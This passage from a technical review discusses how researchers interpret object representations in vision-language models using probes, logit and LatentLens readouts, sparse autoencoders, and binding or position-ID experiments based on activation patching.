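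The readout is more likely than the choice of layer to be the main reason. A two-layer network can combine two vectors in ways that a quadratic probe can't, and an attention head uses comparisons that MAE learned during its own training. As for the choice of layer, Li and colleagues searched all layers of MAE and found nothing much above the baseline, while the last layer was enough on the dots.

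The low scores are also a reason to suspect the probe. MAE has to fill in missing patches at the right places, so its vectors almost certainly contain position. The distance between two patches should be enough to lift a probe well above an AUC of 0.54 on ordinary pairs, so a probe that scores this low has probably failed to extract information that the vectors contain.

Random pair sampling also puts MAE at a disadvantage. MAE is trained to predict pixels, which doesn't directly reward giving all dogs similar vectors. This hurts its score on random pairs, where category alone solves nearly everything, but not on pairs such as two zebras at matched distances, where category is useless. On the zebra pairs, even plain cosine similarity worked better with MAE's vectors than with DINOv2's (0.62 against 0.56). Pair sampling can't explain everything, since category should also have helped the label-trained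 networks on the dots, where MAE still beat them. Settling the matter would require testing every readout at every layer of same-sized encoders on one set of matched pairs. Until someone does that, a low score for MAE on a quadratic probe is weak evidence that masked reconstruction fails to produce object representations.

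## Reading visual tokens as words and as learned features

A probe detects only the property that researchers trained it to detect, such as whether two patches lie on the same object. Once a patch's vector enters the language model as a visual token, researchers can compare it with the model's vectors for words, without choosing a property in advance. If the token for a patch on a dog's ear is close to the vector for "dog", "ear" or "brown", this gives some idea of what the token represents. Researchers call such methods lenses.

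### Three lenses in one scheme

Krojer and colleagues, who developed the newest of the three lenses below, describe all of them as one procedure. It starts from a set of descriptions $d_j$, each with a reference vector $r_j$ as long as a visual token's vector. Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector of visual token $i$ after layer $\ell$ of the language model. The lens computes a score for every description,

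$$s_j = f\big(h_i^{(\ell)},\, r_j\big)$$

and returns the descriptions with the highest scores. The lenses differ in their reference vectors and in the similarity function $f$.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | the vectors that words have as they enter the model | cosine | words or parts of words |
| Logit lens | the rows of the final matrix, which scores each possible next word | dot product | words or parts of words |
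| LatentLens | the vectors that words in captions have after various layers | cosine | a word and the caption around it |

The embedding lens is a natural first choice because visual tokens enter the model at the same point as word vectors. The logit lens relies on the fact that each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a vector halfway through may already point towards the model's eventual output. But both lenses compare every layer with the same fixed vectors, while a word's vector changes a great deal inside a language model. "Bank" enters with the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money, and its vector comes to reflect the meaning only in later layers. LatentLens therefore takes its reference vectors from inside the model, after the surrounding words have influenced them.

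### The logit lens on LLaVA and newer models

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 and found that, in the later layers, many visual tokens decoded to words for whatever was in their patch. There was little reason to expect this, because earlier research had found that a projector's output doesn't decode into meaningful words, and LLaVA isn't trained to predict anything at the positions of the visual tokens.

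To measure this, they took 170 COCO photographs with an object that filled about a sixth of the picture. They calculated the percentage of the object's tokens that had the correct category word as their top result, using whichever layer worked best for each image. The average was 23.7%, and the best layer was usually about three quarters of the way through the model. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from another family, the average was 6.5%.

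Choosing the best layer for each image makes these percentages too high, but requiring the exact category word makes them too low. For example, tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to "cross" and the first part of "diamond", which are accurate but would count as failures. Some of the decoded information may also have no effect on the model. In a picture of apples, a few background tokens decoded to numbers, perhaps the number of apples, and overwriting those tokens didn't change the model's description.

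The words tend to appear partway through the language model. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens on a plate decode to nothing meaningful in the early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. The early layers may already contain the name in a form that the logit lens can't read, so this pattern doesn't show that the model represents the plate before its name, which would make the representation label-free in processing.

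The lens can also fail near the output. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image patches in layers 26 to 28 of a VLM decoded mostly to commas, articles and prepositions. The paper attributes this to a component that all the vectors share and that comes from text. Suppose a token's vector is (5, 2), the reference vector for the comma is (1, 0) and the one for "bench" is (0.2, 1). The dot products are 5 and 3, so the lens returns the comma. If we remove the shared first component, the token becomes (0, 2), the dot products become 0 and 2, and the lens returns "bench". After a correction of this kind, the paper's examples decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

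Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) report in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that the logit lens often works poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They think this is because information about the image moves from the visual tokens to the text tokens. That explanation seems doubtful, because later tokens can use information from a visual token without changing it, and visual tokens can't use information from a question that comes after them. The newer models may instead keep the information in directions that the output matrix doesn't read.

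Their remedy is to train the model so that the lens works. For a word $v$ such as "cat", let $P$ be all the visual tokens and $P'$ those inside a human-drawn box around the cat. They add this loss to the usual one:

$$-\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}\log p(v\mid h_s)\;-\;\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\in P\setminus P'}\log\big(1-p(v\mid h_s)\big)$$

Here $p(v\mid h_s)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to $v$ at token $s$. The first term raises the probability of "cat" inside the box and the second lowers it everywhere else. The resulting maps of "cat" are much sharper, but they can't be evidence that the model learned to represent cats without labels, since the training supplied both the word and the location. The loss also handles individual objects poorly. If a picture contained two cats and the box enclosed only one, the loss would lower the probability of "cat" at the other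 cat's tokens.

### LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues built the reference vectors for LatentLens from 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". They ran these descriptions through each language model and stored the words' vectors after each of eight layers, keeping at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry at each layer. If a visual token on a church tower is closest to the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", LatentLens returns that word along with its phrase.

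They tested it on nine VLMs they built by pairing each of three encoders (DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, which like CLIP was trained on captions) with each of three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3), training only the projector. They also tested six VLMs that others had released, including LLaVA-1.5.

A lens returns its five best words for any vector, even random noise, so someone has to decide whether the words fit. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 decide, giving it the five words and the picture, with a red box enclosing the token's patch and the eight patches around it. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word described something visible in the box, something conceptually related to the box's contents, or something visible elsewhere in the picture.

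To check GPT-5, the authors judged 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. They report a kappa of 0.68, which implies that chance alone would give about 51%. This is good agreement for such a loose question, though the people who checked the judge had also designed the lens.

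Averaged over all 15 models and all layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. The gap was widest where the logit lens did worst. Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer before applying the output matrix, on four of their pairs:

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens, % | Tuned lens, % | LatentLens, % |
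|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

Pictures that contain printed text show one reason for the gap. On a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato". The logit lens uses the model's output matrix, which predicts the next word, so it can return a likely continuation instead of what the patch contains.

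LatentLens did less well on some of the released models. It reached 86% on Molmo-7B and between 55% and 62% on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to 35% on two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Nobody has explained the drop, so the 68% can't be assumed to hold for VLMs in general. Each percentage for one model at one layer is based on 100 patches, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points.

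The choice of captions probably matters more than their number. When only a random 1% of the stored vectors were used, the share of interpretable tokens in three of the pairs fell only from 72% to 67%. But the captions mostly describe objects, and 45% to 50% of the words that LatentLens returned were nouns, while less than 1% were words for shape or texture. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may be partly responsible. For example, a token that represented only fur could easily be closest to the word "dog" in a caption about a furry dog.

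### Names at the first layer

LatentLens compares a visual token with words at several depths of the language model to find which depth fits best. Even when a visual token had just entered the model, its closest matches were usually words from the middle layers. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the matches came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, they came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's own layer. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six released models.

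Their explanation is that the encoder has already done for images what a language model's early layers do for text. The word "bank" needs several layers to incorporate context from its sentence, but a patch on a dog's ear has already exchanged information with the rest of the picture in the encoder's 24 layers. Consistent with this, the visual tokens changed little as they passed through a frozen language model. Their cosine similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for words it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

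This undermines the conclusion suggested by the plate example. With the logit lens, names first appear in the middle layers, so there could be an earlier stage where the model represents the object but not its name. But with LatentLens, names are readable from the first layer. The delay was therefore at least partly a limitation of the logit lens, and any stage before names is more likely to be in the encoder. None of these lenses can detect such a stage there, because an encoder like DINOv2 has no vocabulary to compare its vectors with.

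### Where DINOv2's words come from

DINOv2's visual tokens were about as interpretable as CLIP's. The words must have been introduced after the encoder, but this result doesn't show how much of what they express was already in the encoder's vectors.

The projector handles each patch separately, so it can only return different words for two patches if their DINOv2 vectors differ. It can learn to map one region of DINOv2's vector space to "dog" and another to "car", but no projector could separate dogs from cars if they were mixed together in that space. Printed text provides a test of this limit. Patches on a printed word matched the word itself with CLIP, whereas Krojer and colleagues report generic matches such as "screenshot" with DINOv2. DINOv2 presumably doesn't represent which word is printed in a form that the projector could use, so training on captions couldn't supply that information.

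Whether visual tokens can be read as words depends heavily on training the projector with captions. Using OLMo and CLIP, Krojer and colleagues trained a projector on a different task, in which the model answered "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and none of the top five words matched those from the projector trained on captions. CLIP had itself learned from captions, but this didn't make up for the change in the projector's training. The same would very likely hold for DINOv2, although they ran this experiment only with CLIP.

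The encoder doesn't fix the exact words either. Repeating the caption training from a different random start left only 2.5 of the top five words unchanged on average. But a linear projector worked as well as one with three layers, so the captions seem to teach a fairly simple translation. This suggests that the encoder distinguishes between kinds of thing and the projector supplies the words for them. The paper's ablations don't include training a projector on captions with an untrained encoder, which would show how much a projector can achieve from colour and position alone.

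The top-or-bottom experiment also shows how lenient the standard is. About 38% of tokens still counted as interpretable, more than the average for either of the older lenses, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Part of the 68% may therefore come from words that would suit almost any picture.

### Unnamed objects and identical dogs

A lens that answers in words has an obvious blind spot. Suppose a photograph contains a gadget that nobody has named. The lens will return the nearest words it has, perhaps "metal", "handle" or "tool". A model that represents the gadget as one whole thing could produce these words, and so could a model that only represents shiny material in a certain place. Failing to find a word is no evidence that the object is missing, either. (Experiments with nameless shapes, described later, test this directly.)

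Objects with names present a different problem, which is telling apart two of the same kind. In a photograph of two brown dogs, the tokens on both animals may return "dog" and "brown". These words would be correct, but they don't distinguish the dogs, and feature-placing predicts exactly this result. LatentLens can return longer, more detailed phrases. In a sample of 50 interpretable tokens, the authors judged that the phrase improved on the single word in 64% of cases. However, a phrase like "small brown dog on grass" is still a description that both dogs might fit.

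The readings also cover only a small part of each vector. At layer 16, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its closest match was typically between 0.15 and 0.4. The square of the cosine gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the direction of the match, so that share was typically between about 2% and 16%. The rest of the vector could contain a binding index that separates the two dogs, or nothing of interest, and the lens would return the same words either way. To find out, researchers need a method that breaks up the whole vector without relying on words.

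### Multimodal neurons and sparse autoencoders

The simplest such method is to collect the images that produce large values in each neuron, a single number inside the network. Gabriel Goh and colleagues did this for CLIP in 2021. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goh's team found "multimodal" neurons that respond to particular concepts in images. Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues later found neurons inside a language model that convert visual information into the corresponding words.

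Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, cite a neuron in an older vision network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve both problems by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Zhang and colleagues used this version:

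$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_1(x-b_1)+b_2)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 z + b_3$$

Here $x$ is the vector of one token. The matrix $W_1$ and the biases produce a score for every dictionary item, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The columns of $W_2$ are the dictionary items, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, which adds up the chosen items in proportion to their scores. Researchers call each item, together with its score, a feature. The loss has the form

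$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures how much of the vector the reconstruction misses. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, discourages features from going permanently unused. The loss does not involve words or categories.

Zhang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a successor to LLaVA, using about 779,000 samples. The autoencoder had 131,072 features, of which at most 256 could be active for any token. For a patch on a brown dog, a few of these might respond to fur, brown things and animals' heads.

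Features learned without words in the loss still may not represent individual things. The dictionary is the same for every picture, and a feature reduces the loss mainly by being useful in many of them. Fur and the colour brown recur across many pictures, but the particular dog in one holiday photograph doesn't, so giving that dog its own feature would reduce the loss very little. A feature for "belongs to the second object" could recur, and it would work much like a binding index. But the usual ways of labelling features aren't designed to find such a feature, so researchers would have to look for it specifically.

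### Names return when researchers label the features

There were too many features (131,072) to inspect by hand, so Zhang and colleagues had a larger VLM label them. For each feature, they selected the five images with the highest average activation out of 46,684. They masked everything except the most active patches and asked the larger model what the visible regions had in common. For one feature, the answer was French fries. The larger model could also answer that there was no common pattern.

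They then checked the labels by using a segmentation system to outline whatever each label named, and measured how much the outline overlapped with the feature's active patches. The overlap averaged 0.20 over 5,000 features, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Human experts judged 75% of 60 sampled labels correct, and GPT-4o approved 89% of a larger sample. The labels are much better than chance, but an overlap of 0.20 leaves a lot of the active area unexplained.

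This procedure reintroduces names at two points, and both make it harder to find features that represent individuals. First, the larger model looks for something that five different photographs share, which will nearly always be a kind, a part, a material or a colour. They might all show the same famous building, but they wouldn't all show the same ordinary dog. Second, the check outlines *every* object in the image that fits the label. If each picture contained two equally large dogs, a feature that perfectly covered just one of them would have an overlap of only 0.5 with the outline of both, whereas a feature that responded to both could score 1. The measure therefore favours category features over features that distinguish one individual from another.

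It is also unclear how many of the labelled features affect the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues artificially activated 100 object features on a blank white image, the model's description changed for only 11 of them. They caution that other features may have cancelled the effect.

Parekh and colleagues start from a word instead of ending with one. For "dog", they select images where both the human caption and the model's own caption contain the word. They record the language model's internal vector at the point where it produces "dog", put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, and look for a small dictionary $U$ and a table of weights $V$ that minimise

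$$\lVert Z-UV\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert V\rVert_1 \quad\text{with } V\ge 0 \text{ and } \lVert u_k\rVert_2\le 1$$

Each column $u_k$ of $U$ is one concept, and the columns of $V$ give the amount of each concept in each image. The second term keeps most of these amounts at or near zero. No amount can be negative, so the method can only add concepts, which makes the results easier to interpret.

With 20 concepts for "dog", the dictionary separated black dogs, brown dogs, long-haired dogs, puppies, dogs at play and hot dogs. Parekh and colleagues named each concept by applying the logit lens to $u_k$ and keeping only English words of at least three letters. They tested the names on new photographs using a CLIP-based score of how well words fit an image. The words for the strongest concept scored 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions.

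Names therefore enter this method twice, first when the researcher picks "dog" and again when the output matrix turns each concept into words. Each image supplies only one vector, taken from the position of a word in the caption, not from patches. A photograph of two dogs would get a single set of weights, which couldn't show which dog is the puppy. For a photograph of one dog, the method might return "long-haired", "small" and "black and white". As Pylyshyn pointed out about stored descriptions, such a list identifies a thing only if nothing else in view fits it.

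Applying a dictionary to the encoder instead of the language model would keep captions out of the vectors. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies DINO's concepts. Features learned from DINOv2's vectors would be label-free in training, since neither the encoder nor the dictionary would need text. But to report what a feature represents, a researcher still has to look at the images that activate it and choose a name. A good alternative would be to test whether the feature separates two similar-looking objects in one picture, which would make the measurement label-free as well.

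### Dimensions that order kinds of object

Some studies that report "object representations" in VLMs are designed to study kinds of object. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgments from language models and VLMs about triplets of objects. In the usual form of this task, the subject picks the odd one out of three, for example the car from a dog, a cat and a car. The choices show which pairs the subject treats as similar, and a fitting procedure uses them to place all the objects in a space where similar ones lie close together.

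The 1,854 objects could form about a billion triplets, and the models judged fewer than 1 in 200 of them. Even so, 66 dimensions were enough for a stable space that predicted the models' choices. People could interpret the dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgments. The space also matched patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain. This is strong evidence that these models organise kinds of object similarly to people, at least in the judgments they produce.

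However, each of the 1,854 objects in the study is a kind, such as "dog" or "car", with one position in the space, so two dogs in a photograph would share the same 66 numbers. A model could represent the similarities between kinds exactly as people do and still be unable to distinguish the two dogs. Another model that tracked each dog perfectly might not represent dogs as more similar to cats than to cars.

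## Finding how a model keeps several objects apart

To answer questions about a picture of two dogs, a VLM has to keep each dog's features together, which is called the binding problem. Researchers have mostly used coloured shapes to study how VLMs do this, because they can control exactly which features the shapes share. They began with pictures that models get wrong.

### Errors when objects share features

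Declan Campbell and colleagues argued in 2024 that the binding problem explains why VLMs fail at some tasks that people find easy, such as counting and visual search. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that this work linked errors to having more objects in the picture and more features shared between them.

Assouel and colleagues measured the effect with a scene description task. The model gets a picture of several objects and has to complete a caption that describes all but one of them. In one version, nine objects on a 3 by 3 grid all differ in both colour and shape. In the other, the nine objects are all the combinations of three colours and three shapes. Qwen2-VL-7B completed 99% of captions correctly when the objects shared no features and 89% when they did. On a 4 by 4 grid, the figures were 79% and 59%.

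A model could score highly on distinct shapes without binding, that is, without linking each colour to its shape. After the caption describes eight objects, only one colour and one shape in the picture remain unmentioned, so the model could find the answer by elimination. When objects share features, the caption has already mentioned every colour and every shape, so a list of the features present isn't enough to identify the missing object.

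Newer models make fewer of these errors. *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, an independent attempt to repeat the work, published on a personal blog without peer review, gives these results for the 3 by 3 grid:

| Model | Distinct shapes, % correct | Shared features, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.6 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 76.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.8 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.0 | 92.9 |
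| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.9 | 95.5 |

With only four shapes, all five models scored 99% or more. These are fairly small open models, so the results don't indicate how often the largest current models make such errors.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in how models represent combinations of features. A model could give "red T" a vector unrelated to the one for "red L", or it could build both from a shared part for red. They compared the vectors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced for single coloured letters with an idealised version of each scheme. The similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.93 with the shared-parts scheme and at 0.63 with the other. They then showed the model 50 letters and asked whether they included a particular one, such as a green T. The model's attention went mainly to letters that shared the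 target's colour or shape. Shared parts let a model represent new combinations of familiar features, but they also make a green L a partial match for a green T.

### Binding IDs in language models

Language models have the same problem with text. After "the square is red and the circle is green", a model has to keep "red" with "square". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models do this with binding IDs, vectors that the model adds to the vectors of words that belong together. In simplified form,

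$$h_{\text{square}} = f_{\text{square}} + b_1, \quad h_{\text{red}} = f_{\text{red}} + b_1, \quad h_{\text{circle}} = f_{\text{circle}} + b_2, \quad h_{\text{green}} = f_{\text{green}} + b_2$$

Here $f$ describes the word and $b$ marks the group it belongs to. Neither $b_1$ nor $b_2$ contains anything about squares or colours, so the same two vectors would also work for "Ann lives in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo". If a researcher swaps $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the two colour words and changes nothing else, the model should describe the square as green. Feng and Steinhardt did produce systematic errors by editing binding IDs.

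Later studies found that these indices often represent the order in which a text mentions objects. If a text describes the contents of boxes A, B and C, a model answering a question about box B finds an index for "second" and uses it to retrieve the second box's contents. A picture has no order of mention, so a VLM needs some other basis for its indices.

### Three groups of attention heads

Assouel and colleagues propose that VLMs use space. They call the indices position IDs. Their first version covered only Qwen2-VL-7B, and Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in the final version of *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, extended it to seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left and a green circle on the right, and the caption reads "This is an image with a red square and a". On their account, the language model completes it in three stages:

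1. At the words "red square", *ID retrieval heads* match the description to patches in the picture and copy the index of that object, "left".
2. At the last word, *ID selection heads* compute the index of the object that the caption hasn't mentioned yet, "right".
3. *Feature retrieval heads* use "right" to find the circle's patches and copy "green" and "circle" from them.

The vectors at the last word change in the predicted order. In layers 18 to 21 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 28 layers, their similarities across pictures mostly reflected the missing object's position, and in layers 23 to 26 they reflected its colour and shape. At the caption's words, the position of the object described was clearest in layers 14 to 17.

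To find the heads responsible, the researchers used activation patching on pictures of two objects. They copied one head's output from a second run into the first and calculated

$$s = \big(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\big)$$

where $M(c)[a]$ is the model's score for answer $a$ in the original run $c$, $c^*$ is the patched run, $a$ is the original answer and $a^*$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after patching. Suppose "green" scores 8 and "red" scores 3 in the original run, and patching a head changes these to 5 and 6. Then $s = (6-5)-(3-8) = 6$, a large effect in the predicted direction.

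The second picture is chosen to test whether a head outputs an index or a description. For the ID selection heads, it contains the same two objects with their places swapped, and the caption stays the same. The missing object is the green circle in both runs, so a head that outputs "green" or "circle" would leave the answer unchanged. A head that outputs an index would produce "left" in the second run, because the circle is now on the left. Copying "left" into the first run would point the model to the square, and it should answer "red", repeating an object the caption has already described. The test for ID retrieval heads uses the same pictures but patches the words "red square". For feature retrieval heads, the second picture keeps the places and changes the missing object, say to a blue triangle, and the predicted answer is "blue".

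In Qwen2-VL-7B, the high-scoring heads were mainly in layers 12 to 16 for ID retrieval, 18 and 19 for selection, and 20 to 27 for feature retrieval. The blog reproduction found the same order in most models, and also in Idefics2-8B, which the original work didn't include. The groups overlapped in three of the larger or newer models, but the reproduction used one sample per condition, while the original averaged 50 samples.

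Better support comes from a separate group's paper, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square next to the middle one. They then replaced the last word's vector with the one from a run with different colours and a different question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, doing this at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the original picture's colour at the position that answered the other question. From layer 23 onwards, the model gave the other picture's answer. The vector therefore contains a position before it contains a colour, and this order was the same in all five models studied.

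### Swapping the indices of a red square and a green circle

If feature retrieval heads find an object by its index, changing the indices on the patches should make the model describe the wrong object. Assouel and colleagues tested this by editing the patches' keys, the vectors that attention compares with a query. They first averaged the difference between the keys at two places over many pictures with varying objects,

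$$D = \mathbb{E}\,[k_{\text{right}} - k_{\text{left}}]$$

then added $D$ to the keys of the left object and subtracted it from those of the right one.

Suppose the red square is on the left, the green circle is on the right, and each key has only three numbers, for content, "left" and "right". The square's key is (0.5, 1, 0) and the circle's is (−0.5, 0, 1). Every colour and shape appears equally often in both places, so the content differences cancel in the average and $D$ = (0, −1, 1). When the question is "What is the colour of the square?", earlier heads have located the square on the left, so the feature retrieval head's query is (0, 3, 0).

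| | Square's key | Circle's key | Scores | Weights | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the swap | (0.5, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 1) | 3 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.05 | red |
| after the swap | (0.5, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 1, 0) | 0 and 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | green |

The picture hasn't changed, and the square's patches still contain "red". The model calls the square green only because the index "left" now leads to the circle's patches. If the head had found the square by its shape, it would have used the content entry, which the swap doesn't change, and the model would still have answered "red".

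On pictures of four objects, this edit made Qwen2-VL-7B give the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. It worked only in layers 21 to 28, where the feature retrieval heads are. The final version reports that a similar edit was highly effective in six models, but the blog reproduction did not get this result. Its LLaVA models often ended their reply without naming a colour. Changing the prompt fixed this, but the swap still failed. Using 36 samples to identify the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't help either. The reproduction may be at fault, since details such as which patches count as part of an object may matter, but the swap still needs to be reproduced independently.

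A related edit has held up better in reproduction. Assouel and colleagues rendered realistic scenes with two coloured animals and replaced "left" with "right", or the reverse, in the outputs of the first two groups of heads and in the queries of the third. For every model and group, the model then gave the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time. These are the best results from many settings of the edit's strength and the number of heads. The reproduction found similarly strong effects, except for the ID retrieval heads in LLaVA models.

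Weak indices also seem to cause some of the errors on shapes that share features. The model represented position less clearly in those trials, at the caption's words and at the last word. The researchers replaced the last word's vector at layer 18 with the average from trials with distinct shapes and the same target position. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94% on the 3 by 3 grid and from 59% to 70% on the 4 by 4 grid, which closes about half the gap. Some gain is expected because the new vector points the model to the right place, but the result suggests that the later stages often work when they receive a clear index, so much of the error arises earlier. In the reproduction, the change in accuracy on the 3 by 3 grid ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8.

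### One ordering signal from the encoder and one from the language model

Position IDs could come from the vision encoder, or the language model could construct them from the visual tokens. Cui and colleagues tested this by replacing visual tokens in one picture with tokens from another. The squares are red, green and blue from left to right in the first picture, and blue, green and red in the second. They replaced the red square's tokens in the first picture with the red square's tokens from the second, and did the same for the blue square. The colours stay in the same order, but the red tokens now come from the right-hand side of a picture. If the tokens carry information about order, the model's answer to "the colour of the square to the left of the green square" should change from red to blue.

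Exchanging the whole vertical strip of tokens that contained each square, background included, reliably changed the answer, while exchanging only the squares' own tokens did not. In Qwen2-VL-7B, exchanging strips worked on the visual tokens as they entered the language model, before its first layer, so the encoder must have supplied the order. A linear probe trained to classify squares as left, middle or right also labelled the empty background above and below each square with that square's position.

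Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's signal by replacing each square's tokens with those of an identical square that stood alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from a blank image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing gives 33%. The remaining accuracy suggests a second source of information about the squares' order, which they located by patching. With the encoder's signal gone, exchanging just the squares' tokens changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. Presumably the language model works out the order from the tokens' positions in its input sequence. Cui and colleagues regard this as a backup, since it had little influence while the encoder's signal was present.

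Pixtral-12B is an exception. Strip patching had no effect on it until layer 8 of the language model, so it seems to rely on the second source alone. It answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, while the other four models got at least 98%.

### Correcting errors in photographs

Cui and colleagues next tried to strengthen the encoder's signal in ordinary photographs. They used COCO pictures with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or the right of a newspaper. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer with the two options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. To strengthen the signal, they added the directions that the position probes had learned, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to every visual token.

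| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy without the edit, % | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| errors corrected, best $\alpha$ for each item, % | 54.5 | 40.2 |
| errors corrected, one $\alpha$ for all items, % | 42.6 | 26.8 |
| errors corrected, random directions, best $\alpha$ for each item, % | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| accuracy when all items were rerun with $\alpha$ = 6, % | 70.9 | 53.6 |

Choosing the best strength for each item requires knowing the right answer, so the first set of corrections is an upper limit. The last row is the best guide to practical value because it includes correct answers that the edit made wrong. Qwen2-VL-2B gained 11 points, but Gemma gained less than one because the edit broke 18.5% of the answers that had been right. Larger Qwen models hardly need the edit, since without it Qwen2-VL-7B answered 96% of its items correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99%.

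The edit also may not amplify anything. In the paper's formula, it adds the same vector to every token, so the differences between left-hand and right-hand tokens don't change. Any benefit must come from how later layers respond to the shift. The comparison with random directions still shows that the probe's directions matter, but not that errors occur because the order signal is too weak.

The directions did not depend on the kind of object. A probe trained on a different set of photographs corrected 48% of Qwen2-VL-2B's left-right errors on COCO, and one trained on COCO corrected 47%. A left-right probe also corrected 33% of above-below errors, compared with 35% for an above-below probe. The two axes may therefore share a component that represents something like "first" and "second".

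### Pointing to one object at a time

Treisman proposed that people avoid mixing up the features of different objects by attending to one location at a time. Some VLMs can do something similar in text. Molmo, an open family of models, learned to "point" by writing each object's coordinates before giving an answer such as a count. Molmo-7B's training rewarded only the text, so Haputhanthri and colleagues examined whether its internal attention also moves from object to object.

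While the model wrote a pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the object at that location, most closely in layer 19. When the researchers gave it the attention map from another point, it tended to write coordinates that matched that point instead. A few heads in layer 19, which they call search heads, produced most of this effect.

Swapping the maps also showed that the model must keep some record of its progress. If it received the map of a later object, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. If it received the map of an earlier object, it carried on with the objects it had yet to count instead of starting again from that one. The record could be a list of the objects already counted. But the model works through objects in a regular order, and the text it has written includes their coordinates, so a record of the last place it reached might be enough.

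One test of whether pointing reduces binding errors compared two trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The direct version answered immediately, while the pointing version first wrote the position, shape and colour of each object. In the search task with 50 letters, training pictures contained at most one target. Both versions learned this almost perfectly, but only the pointing version still worked when there were more targets. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut. In the counting task, both versions trained on pictures of up to ten objects, and only the pointing version could count 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for larger counts, perhaps partly because training had never rewarded an answer above ten.

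The pointing version also received much more information in training, including each object's features, but a control version that wrote each object's shape and colour with dots in place of the coordinates did worse. So did a version that wrote the coordinates after the description. The location therefore helps most when it comes first, as it would if the model used it to look up the features. On photographs, pointing again improved counting beyond the training range, but the versions with and without pointing both struggled even with counts they had trained on. Haputhanthri and colleagues say that pointing eliminates binding errors, but these experiments support that claim only for simple shapes.

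### A place or a thing

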